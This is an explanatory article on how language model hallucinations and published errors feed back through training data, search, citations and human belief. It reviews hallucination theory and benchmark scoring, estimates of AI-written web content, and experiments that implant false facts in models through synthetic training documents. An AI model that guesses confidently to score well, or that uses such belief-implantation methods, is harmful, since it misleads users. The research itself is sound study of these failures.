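# How Language Model Errors Spread Through Training Data, Search, Citations and Belief

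## How a model's mistake can come back as a source

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Some of what it writes is false, and people publish some of those errors on websites and in articles and books, where they look like any other text. Developers then collect this text to train later models, search tools return it, authors cite it, and readers believe it and repeat it in their own words. An error can then be mistaken for evidence that the original claim was true. Whether it disappears, persists or spreads depends on the path it takes and how often somebody checks.

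### How a model learns and answers

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, they have it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, a training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Nobody labels the sentences true or false. The result is a base model, which continues a text the way similar texts usually continue. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights further to turn the base model into an assistant. They train it on sample answers, use human ratings of its replies, or let it attempt problems with checkable solutions and reinforce the successful attempts.

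A model's weights contain statistical regularities from which it can often reconstruct a fact, but no index of documents and no reliable record of where the fact came from. An answer from the weights alone also reflects the world as it was when the developers gathered the training text.

In retrieval, the software turns the question into a search, fetches documents and places passages from them next to the question. The model writes its answer from both, and its weights do not change. A correction on a web page can therefore affect answers as soon as a search tool fetches the new version, but it reaches the weights only when developers train the model again. The weights still matter during retrieval, because a good search depends on what the model learned in training. The launch post for *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis,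 gives the example of a question about "MCP" where the context made clear that the letters meant Model Context Protocol. A search for "Multi Client Persistence" would fetch the wrong pages.

### Why models state falsehoods

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no source. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

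Base models reproduce errors from their training data, which explains some hallucinations. But Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proved that a model trained in the usual way on error-free text would still produce falsehoods.

The proof compares writing with judging. Take a collection of statements, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half of them errors picked at random, and ask of each whether it is valid. Any language model can serve as the judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold (one divided by the number of possible errors). A model that judges badly in this sense must also write badly:

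error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training distribution. Both subtracted terms are usually small. With birthdays, |V| is much smaller than |E| because each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because a model with a sizeable δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

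The bound on errors depends on the misjudgement rate. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model rarely misjudges it. But no pattern predicts a birthday that the training text never mentions, so the model can judge it little better than chance. For a set of questions made up entirely of such facts, the bound approaches 100%.

Kalai and colleagues estimated how common these gaps are using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. In a simplified model of arbitrary facts, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, for instance in an obituary, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Country capitals appear so often that models rarely get them wrong. The exact theorem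 subtracts δ and two further corrections from the lower bound on the hallucination rate. For birthdays, one of these corrections is about half a percentage point, and the other shrinks as the data grow, to about 1.5 points at a hundred million training examples.

Rarity does not fully explain why models invent references to books and articles, a problem Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of this work published in *Nature*. Few references should appear only once, because authors and publishers mention their works in many places, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues think the likely cause is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

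Repetition helps a model learn false claims as well as true ones. If a false claim appears on hundreds of pages, nothing in next-word prediction prevents a model from learning it as firmly as the name of a capital. When a model invents a different birthday each time it is asked, no single date is likely to be repeated that often unless somebody publishes one and others copy it.

Post-training could remove many of these errors, because a model can learn to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. They attribute the persistence of hallucination largely to the tests developers use to compare and select models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a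 wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Search does not remove the incentive, because guessing still improves the expected score when the search doesn't produce a confident answer. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With a penalty of 9 points, for example, a model gains by answering only when it is more than 90% confident.

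How far the tests are to blame is less settled than the mathematics. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of them, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong, so its accuracy was slightly higher. The comparison shows that scoring by accuracy favours guessing, but the models differ in too many other ways for it to show what caused their behaviour. The *Nature* paper comes closer by testing a single safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The scores that Kalai and colleagues report for GPT-5 imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% of questions. Accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.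 When the questions included the scoring rules, a version of the safeguard no longer lowered accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which the experimenters changed the reward during training. Moderate credit for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Hallucination has become less common but has not gone away. When Artificial Analysis launched its test in November 2025, it found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version of the test without the questions that had become too easy. The model answered 79% of questions correctly. Its net score of 67 (correct minus incorrect answers) implies that it got about 12% wrong, so when it failed to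 answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more often than not. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer on only 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, so the model that knows the most is evidently not always the one most willing to abstain.

### Four routes and four kinds of damage

Published errors return through training data, through retrieval, through the citation record and through what people come to believe.

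A model's mistake can return slowly through training or more quickly through search. Developers gather web text for their next model, including pages that models wrote, and some also train on model output deliberately. An error learned this way is hard to remove because it is in the model's weights and there is no page to delete. Search needs no new training, so a search tool can find a false page soon after it goes up, and a chatbot can then present the claim with a link. Chatbots have described bixonimania, an invented disease, as real.

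An error can enter the citation record when an author asks a model for literature and cites a paper that does not exist. If a second author copies the reference, two real publications now cite the nonexistent paper. Human belief is the hardest route to observe because the error can spread without the model's wording. A reader might pick up a claim from a chatbot and write it into a report from memory months later. Software that looks for machine-written text would be unlikely to flag the report, since a person wrote it.

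An error that spreads by one route can then spread by the others. If a journalist repeats a chatbot's false claim from memory in an article, search tools can find the article, and developers can later collect it as training data.

False statements are the most obvious errors to spread along these routes, but slanted framing, loss of rare knowledge and outdated answers can spread too. Framing is slanted when emphasis, wording and omission favour one reading of the facts. A summary of a strike that relies entirely on the employer's account may be slanted even if every sentence is accurate. Rare knowledge can be lost when models keep reproducing what is common and leave out unusual cases, minority views or regional words. The best-known form of this is model collapse, in which models degrade because they train on the output of earlier models. Answers can also become outdated, as when copies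 of a minister's name, correct when written, keep circulating after the minister has left office. A fact-checker who checks each sentence will catch false statements and perhaps outdated ones, but may well miss slanted framing, and will have no sentence to check where knowledge is missing.

### Persistence, amplification and compounding

An error persists if it stays in circulation without spreading, like a false page that nobody copies or takes down. It is amplified if it leads to more copies but the copying tapers off. It compounds if each round of copying produces at least as much error as the one before, so the total keeps growing.

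Some arithmetic makes the difference between amplification and compounding easier to see. It is an illustration only, and the values of R below are not measurements. Suppose that each copy of an error leads, on average, to R further copies. The original produces R copies, those produce R × R, and so on, so the total, including the original, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), when R is below 1.

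If R is 0.5, one error eventually becomes two copies in total, including the original. The total is five if R is 0.8 and twenty if R is 0.95. If R is exactly 1, every round adds another copy and the total grows without limit. If R is 1.2, the total passes 32 after ten rounds and grows faster with each round.

Corrections lower R. If checkers catch half of all copies before anybody reproduces them, an R of 0.8 falls to 0.4, and the total falls from five copies to fewer than two. An R of 1.2 falls to 0.6, so an error that would have spread without limit stops at a total of two and a half copies. But a correction has this effect only if it reaches the people or systems doing the copying. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several gave misinformation both before and after the charity had published its own articles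 on the subject.

If models keep adding new errors, some will stay in circulation even when R is below 1. For example, if models add 100 new errors each round, R is 0.8, and each copy is active for only one round, the number in circulation settles at 500. In practice, R would vary by route and by claim, and it would fall once most of the people inclined to repeat a claim had done so. Counting copies works best for false statements. It is of little use for studying the loss of rare knowledge, where the harm comes from what nobody reproduces.

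### Circular sourcing before AI

This can happen without a language model. In July 2008, Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York City, edited the Wikipedia entry on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was "also known as" a Brazilian aardvark. He had made the name up and gave no source. The journalist Eric Randall told the story in *The New Yorker* in 2014. According to passages quoted in *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark* (Walsh, 2014), when Breves searched for the phrase about a year later, he found hundreds of websites about coatis, and his edit was still in place.

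The Signpost (2024), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, lists the *Independent*, the *Daily Express*, *Metro* and the *Daily Telegraph* among the newspapers that later used the name, along with works from the university presses of Chicago and Cambridge. Wikipedia asks its editors to support claims with published sources, which the nickname now had. *Wikipedia is an error multiplier* (Why Evolution Is True, 2014) quotes another part of Randall's article, which reports that the coati entry came to cite a 2010 *Telegraph* article as evidence for the nickname. Editors removed the name about six years after the joke, once Randall's article had appeared.

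The webcomic xkcd calls the process "citogenesis" and has a flow chart of it. Careless writers copy claims from Wikipedia, and editors there then cite their articles as sources. Slightly more careful writers, who repeat only claims with citations, then produce more articles to cite. Checking only that a claim has a source therefore gives little protection, because it doesn't show where the source got the claim.

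Randall could trace the nickname because Wikipedia keeps a dated public record of every edit, and a Google search found no use of the phrase before July 2008. The Signpost similarly recommends checking whether information existed before it appeared in Wikipedia. This check is harder to apply to a chatbot's mistake, which usually begins in a private conversation with no public edit history.

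## How much of the web is written by models, and whether it is less accurate

A chatbot's mistake has to appear on a published page before a search tool can find it or a later model can learn from it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by a model. The study sampled 5.1 million pages captured from 2019 onwards by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies a large part of the public web and whose archive is a main source of training text. The share was low until 2022, then grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

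Other estimates look very different. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) put the share at about 35% of websites newly published by mid-2025. The teams counted different pages and handled the errors of their detection software differently, which explains much of the disagreement.

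### From flagged pages to AI-written pages

All three teams relied on detectors, programs that use a text's wording to classify it as written by a model or a human. Some detectors, such as those made by Pangram, are trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others, such as the open-source Binoculars, measure how predictable the text is to a language model. Both kinds miss some AI text and flag some human text. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written pages it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human-written pages it flags.

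The flagged share mixes correct flags with false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 12% of pages. The share written by models is then (0.12 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or about 14%. Out of 1,000 pages, models wrote about 139. The detector correctly flags 111 of those, misses 28 and wrongly flags 9 of the 861 human-written pages, for a total of 120 flags.

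Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen adjustment. Elazar and Antoniak (2026) needed it in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, which studies research papers on the preprint server arXiv. One of their two detection methods attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to language models, even though these papers predated the use of such models. Without a correction, these false positives would have made review papers look far more AI-written than the rest.

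False positives matter most where AI text is rare. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of websites made up mostly of generated text, gives the example of a web on which 5% of sites are such sites. A detector that caught all of them but had a false-positive rate of 1% would still be wrong about roughly a sixth of the sites it flagged. The study's own method flagged a site that hosts the Bible, probably because the Bible appears so often in language models' training data that its sentences look predictable.

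Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it changes with each new model. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram's commercial detector. The detector flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but the share of AI-rewritten abstracts it missed depended strongly on which model had rewritten them. If sensitivity in the example above were 50% instead of 80%, the same 12% of flagged pages would imply a true share of 22%. He and Govindan's method, which uses Binoculars, caught nearly all the sites they made with the website builder Wix in April 2025, but none of the 67 they made in September 2026, after Wix had overhauled its software. Pangram's detector caught all 67, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000.

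Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on 30 Common Crawl snapshots from before 2022, when the web held so little AI text that they could treat almost every flag as a mistake. Their main detector, Pangram's free Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the English pages in those snapshots and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. They measured sensitivity on texts of known origin, where Open Pangram caught 72.5% of fully AI-generated English texts but only 36.3% of those in other languages. They excluded texts the detector had trained on. Including them would have raised the measured English sensitivity to 90% and made the final estimate about a fifth too low.

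They then corrected the counts separately for each kind of page and weighted the results to match the whole archive. The statistical model gives a 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4%, but the real uncertainty is wider because the calculation assumes that the detectors' error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. In a small pilot, Visokay and colleagues let the false-positive rate drift from one snapshot to the next, and the final estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. A rise in flagged pages could mean more AI text, or more false positives because people have started to write like chatbots, and there is no way to tell which from the flags alone. If newer models escape detection, the true share could be higher than 24%. A quarter is a reasonable central estimate, but it depends heavily on one detector, since their second, Binoculars, was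 nearly uninformative on ordinary web pages.

### Why the estimates differ

The AI share of all web pages is lower than the share of new ones because the web contains decades of pages written before chatbots existed. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 10% of all the pages in their July 2026 sample and on 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Since the detector also flags about 1% of older pages, the two figures are consistent if about 26% of the sample was newer than ChatGPT. The technology site Slashdot applied the figure for newer pages to all web pages in its headline, *One-Third of Web Pages are Now Written With AI, Says Pew Research* (2026).

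Pew and Dolezal and colleagues both found 35%, but the match is weaker support than it looks. According to the Pew Research Center's account of its methods, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random subset. Pew's figure covers all pages dated since late 2022, whereas Dolezal and colleagues looked at what was new in each month up to May 2025. Dolezal and colleagues also took one page per website from the Internet Archive, so a blog with ten pages counted as much as a newspaper with a million.

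Pew sampled only English pages, where AI text is more common. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. This difference alone should have made Pew's figure higher than their overall estimate. The gap to explain is therefore between Pew's 10% and their 33% for English pages, from the same archive and nearly the same month.

Part of the gap comes from which pages each study counted. Visokay and colleagues stripped out menus and other boilerplate, then dropped any page with fewer than 500 characters of text left, which removed 42% of the archive's pages over the whole period. Pew kept such pages, which lowers its estimate, and did not correct for AI text that the detector missed. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages if they counted as Pew did. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%,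 but it does not, so some of the gap remains unexplained. The studies' different score thresholds may explain some of the remainder. Open Pangram gives each text a score from 0 to 1, and Pew counted a page as AI-written from 0.2 upwards, to match Pangram's commercial product. Visokay and colleagues set their threshold by testing the detector on human text. Among English pages from before ChatGPT, the same detector flagged about 1% in Pew's samples and 4.5% in theirs.

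All three teams include pages that a person wrote and a model then edited. He and Govindan used a stricter standard and counted only sites whose prose came mostly from a model, with little human input. Of the sites they sampled from 2020 to 2026, 7.3% met that standard, as did 20.9% of those that first appeared in the archive between January and July 2026. This narrower category may matter more for the spread of errors, because a model that corrects a person's grammar has fewer chances to invent a fact than one that writes the whole page. He and Govindan treat their figures as lower bounds. The share among new sites had reached 25.0% in the first half of 2025, and they suspect that it fell afterwards because their detector had begun to miss text from newer models.

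Studies also disagree about the trend. Graphite, a firm whose results Visokay and colleagues cite, found that the AI share of newly published English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. If new pages keep the same mix, the AI share of the whole web should still rise, but more slowly each year as it approaches that mix. Visokay and colleagues found that it rose faster. Both findings could be right if sites are publishing more or replacing old pages sooner. Otherwise, the results from at least one of the detectors are misleading about the trend.

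### Where the AI text is

AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site by how many other sites link to it and how well linked those sites are. In the top tier, which holds a few hundred platforms and institutions such as the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained AI text in August 2026. The share was 27.5% in the bottom tier, which holds small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two lowest tiers account for nearly four-fifths of the increase in AI text since the end of 2021. An estimated 29.5% of pages at .com addresses contain AI text, compared with about 6% at .edu or .gov addresses.

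Financial incentives explain some of this pattern. He and Govindan found a clear incentive, such as advertising or a service for sale, behind 80% of the sites dominated by AI text and 60% of the others. The advertising income from one group of 18 sites went to a single account. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. Together, the sites had published over 290,000 posts.

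A site with an old web address may still contain mostly generated text. About two-thirds of the AI-dominated sites that He and Govindan found through the search engine Bing had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Some had changed hands or lain unused. HackySackGame.com, for example, was an empty placeholder in 2013 and later offered advice on injuries. Others had simply switched to generated text, such as a car-parts site whose maintenance guides all began with a stray formatting code that chatbots put around their output.

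AI text also appears in publications that later writers are likely to cite. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the detector Pangram on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers had published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated, with higher rates at small local papers and on topics such as the weather. At the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, opinion pieces were 6.4 times more likely than news articles to contain AI text. The researchers read 200 flagged articles and found that 96.5% of their authors had not disclosed using AI, so readers and journalists looking for sources would usually have had no way of knowing.

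### Whether the web has become less accurate

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common fears about AI text, including that it makes the web less accurate. For each of 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025, they sampled newly archived English pages and measured how much of the text was AI-written. For each fear, they also measured a property that should change if the fear were correct, and calculated its correlation with the AI share across the months. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together along a straight line, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls along a straight line as the other rises. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two quantities were unrelated, and the researchers treated values below 0.05 as significant. They also surveyed US adults, about 300 for each statement.

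| Fear | What the researchers measured | Correlation with AI share | p-value | Adults who agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas become less varied | Similarity of meaning between pairs of pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 61% |
| False claims become more common | Share of checked claims that evidence contradicted | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75% |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72% |
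| Pages link to fewer outside sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 70% |
| Text becomes longer and emptier | How far software can compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 | 61% |
| Individual styles disappear | Three-character sequences that pages share | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83% |

Only similarity of meaning and positive tone rose significantly with the AI share. Dolezal and colleagues also compared AI pages directly with the others on these two measures. The average tone score was 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the rest. Similarity was 33% higher among AI pages, but the scores were only 0.070 and 0.053 on a scale with a maximum of 1, so a typical pair of AI pages still had very little in common. Subject matter may explain part of both results. If AI text is concentrated on commercial sites, as He and Govindan found, AI pages would tend to resemble each other and sound upbeat whoever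 had written them.

In the accuracy test, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini extracted up to five specific factual claims from each page, such as dates, statistics and names, and left out opinions, predictions and vague statements. Then 50 people recruited online searched for evidence on each claim and labeled it "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough evidence". Only refuted claims counted as errors.

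That definition covers falsehoods that a reliable source contradicts, but it misses many hallucinations that have no source at all. An invented detail about a small plumbing firm, or a fabricated quotation, may leave no evidence either way. Annotators were told that "not enough evidence" was an acceptable verdict after a thorough search, and such claims did not add to the error rate. Like any claim-by-claim check, the test also missed slanted framing and omission.

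The test was also small. Fifty annotators with five pages each and at most five claims per page could give no more than 1,250 verdicts, or fewer than 40 a month. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the claims on human-written pages are wrong and that AI pages have twice that error rate. As the AI share rises from zero to 35%, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 6.75%. With 40 claims a month, chance typically moves the monthly rate by three or four percentage points. The expected correlation between AI share and error rate is then only a little above 0.1, and with this many months a correlation must be about 0.33 to be significant. If AI pages had eight times the error rate of human-written pages, the expected correlation would be close to 0.6, and the test would probably have detected it. The lack of a significant result is therefore some evidence against a dramatic fall in accuracy,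 but the test could easily have missed a doubling of errors on AI pages.

Even with more data, a monthly correlation could not show that the AI pages were the ones with the errors, because it compares whole months. Anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 could also produce or hide a relationship. Human pages may have changed too, since a writer who rewords a chatbot's error adds to the month's total errors without raising the measured AI share.

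Comparing individual articles avoids some of these problems. Russell and colleagues did this and found that newspaper articles flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times more likely than the others to contain hallucinated claims. Some of the difference could come from the newspapers themselves, since AI use was more common at small local papers, which may have fewer editors to check copy. The result does not necessarily conflict with that of Dolezal and colleagues, who studied the web in general and counted only refuted claims. If 1% of claims on human-written pages were wrong, their test could have missed even an eightfold difference. Nobody has yet shown that the accuracy of the web as a whole has fallen, but no test has been large enough to rule out a moderate fall.

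### What page counts leave out

A page matters to the loop only if a person reads it, a search tool retrieves it or a developer trains on it, and a count of pages measures none of these. Such a count also leaves out much of what people read, because Common Crawl does not reach text behind logins or inside apps, and Visokay and colleagues' 500-character minimum excludes most individual posts, comments and reviews.

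People who follow links probably meet AI text less often than the 24% suggests. A site's PageRank can stand for the share of time that somebody clicking links at random would spend there. Over the whole period, the top tier held 4% of the pages in the study but 30% of that time, and it had the least AI text. Most people do not click at random, though, and search can take them straight to sites with low PageRank. He and Govindan put 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025. For 44% of them, at least one of the first ten results led to a site dominated by AI text. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, at a median position of 12 against 11. Chatbots that search the web also cite AI-written pages.

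For training, the number of words matters more than the number of pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30% of pages with 300 words or more contain AI text, about twice the share among shorter pages. This suggests that AI text could make up a larger share of the archive's words than of its pages. But they count any page a model has edited, and people may have written much of the text on such a page. Developers also filter web text before they train on it, so a page in the archive may never be used for training. Filtering for quality will not necessarily remove generated pages, though. Every page He and Govindan used for their count had already passed a filter designed to select good training text.

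## How false text in training data changes what a model says and does

If a false page passes a developer's filters, a model learns from it the same way it learns from a true one. How much it learns depends on how often the claim appears, how varied the wording is, and how much true text there is on the same subject. Researchers test this by adding known falsehoods to training data. The experiments below cover only one generation of models, not the repeated training on model output that can lead to model collapse.

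### Repetition, competition and variety

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested which of two conflicting answers a model learns by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solutions 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected from frequency alone. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, the correct ones got 49%, so the model had no preference for correct solutions. Making the false rule more common led the model to prefer the false solution, in 72% of comparisons when 60% of solutions followed the rule and in 90% when 80% did.

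By this logic, scattered mistakes should do less damage than a single mistake repeated across many pages. But the evidence comes from toy mathematics, and there was an exception even there. When a consistent false rule corrupted only the first step of each calculation, models still somewhat favored the correct answers.

The share of false text also matters when an existing model is trained further. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, took models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family and continued their training on text about 52 simple facts, such as the capital of France. They varied the text's style, from news to forum posts, and the share of it that gave a false answer. With 10% false text, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. With 50%, they gave it only 27% to 33% of the time, probably because their original training had already taught them the right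 answers. With 90% or more, they gave it more than 55% of the time. Unclear answers stayed about as common as before, so the models mostly switched answers rather than becoming less sure. They often switched abruptly, after long stretches of training in which their preferences barely changed.

Presenting a claim in many kinds of document teaches it to a model more effectively than repeating it in the same words. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model from Meta, on 40,000 model-written documents for each false claim. The documents included news stories, academic papers and textbooks from an imagined world in which the claim was true. After training on the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is about 350°F), the model used the wrong temperature in code for a smart oven. The model kept to most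 such claims after a warning that it had just learned something false, and after four rounds of argument with another model. Training on paraphrases of a single description produced weaker results.

Plausibility also mattered. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A model is therefore more likely to accept an obscure, believable error that many writers have put into their own words than an absurd one that a few sites have copied verbatim.

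### From false answers to wrong decisions

A model may repeat a falsehood when asked about it directly but not act on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, measured this difference with a game called Guess the Capital. They further trained eight models on short statements about countries and their capitals. For some countries, they added statements that named a wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They compared each model with a copy that received true statements in the same positions, to separate the effect of the falsehoods from that of the extra training, which can damage a model even when all the text is true.

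The game board shows eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. The model cannot see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions from memory, each about whether the country's capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers. Any two cards differ on four of the seven questions, so one wrong answer does not change which card the rule picks. Training contains no examples of the game and the rule never changes, so if a different card is picked, the model's answers must have changed.

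The table gives the results after 1,000 false statements per country. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | False capital chosen on direct questions | False card chosen in game: control | False card chosen in game: after false text | Game accuracy: control | Game accuracy: after false text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
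| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

The models chose the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions, but in the game their rate of false choices was only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points higher than in the controls.

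Part of the gap comes from the wording. In the direct questions, the models chose which of two capitals better completed a sentence much like those in the training text. The game's questions were about groups of cities, and much of the false learning did not carry over to them. The smallest model favoured the false capital on every direct question, but on only 42% of the game questions that distinguished it from the true one. The controls favoured it on 27% to 29% of those game questions.

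The picking rule then removes most of the remaining effect, because the false card normally beats the true one only if at least three of the four separating answers favour it. A decision that depended on a single answer would not have this protection. If the four answers were independent and each favoured the false card 42% of the time, the false card would beat the true one on about 21% of boards. At the controls' rate, it would do so on 6% to 7%. The smallest model's observed figures were 21.3% and 6.9%.

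### Why a correct answer can hide the damage

A model can also answer the direct question correctly and still make the wrong decision. After training on 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models each still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the 0.5B model switched from the true card to the false one, and for 12 of the 18 on which the 1.5B model did. Two models both trained on true text differed in this way on only about three boards at the 0.5B size and one or two at 1.5B.

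The result on the direct question depends only on which capital scores higher, not on the size of the lead. For the facts that the 0.5B model still got right, the true capital's average lead shrank from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, which means it went from about 100 million times as probable per token as the false capital to about 1.2 times. A lead that small can easily reverse when the question changes.

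The way a question is asked can also determine whether a model uses a false fact it has learned. Tian and Rizoiu asked one model, which had learned that Berlin was the capital of Chile, for the currency of Chile's capital. It correctly answered "Chilean peso" when asked for the answer alone. When asked to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro". Only four prompts passed all the checks needed for a clean comparison, too few to show how often this happens.

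False text also caused errors other than the false answer. Game accuracy fell in every model. In Gemma it fell by 26.4 points, while choices of the false answer rose by only 10.3 points. If some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the card that best fits all of them may be a third city that no training text linked to the country. Someone looking for the original falsehood would not recognise this error as a result of it.

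### What later training repaired

Further training on unrelated true text did not remove the falsehoods. In one set of runs, Tian and Rizoiu continued training on geography statements that left out the affected countries, and the number of prompts answered with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the correct capitals repaired the direct answers, but its effect on the game depended on how the false statements had entered the training data. In one study, where they had replaced the true ones, the corrected models favoured the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but chose the right card on only 10.8% of boards, below the 12.5% expected from random picks. They had scored between 81% and 94% before the correction, and controls that went through the same correction scored 88.4%.

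The models' answers to the game's questions had become almost uninformative, because the models answered yes about half the time whether yes was right or wrong. The models had not gone back to the false capitals, which accounted for only 25 of the 825 choices. The study does not establish why correction made answers uninformative in models previously trained on falsehoods but not in the controls.

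In a second study, the false statements appeared alongside true ones, as they usually would on the web. Correction again restored the direct answers, and game accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.7%, with no consistent difference from the controls. This milder result is probably the better guide to ordinary training data. However, both studies used three runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and several controls in the second study played poorly, which makes the comparison less reliable.

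### A false story that outlived its number

Real misinformation usually contains more than one claim. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The number came from a police count of 183 people who had faced legal action, including cautions. Police had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

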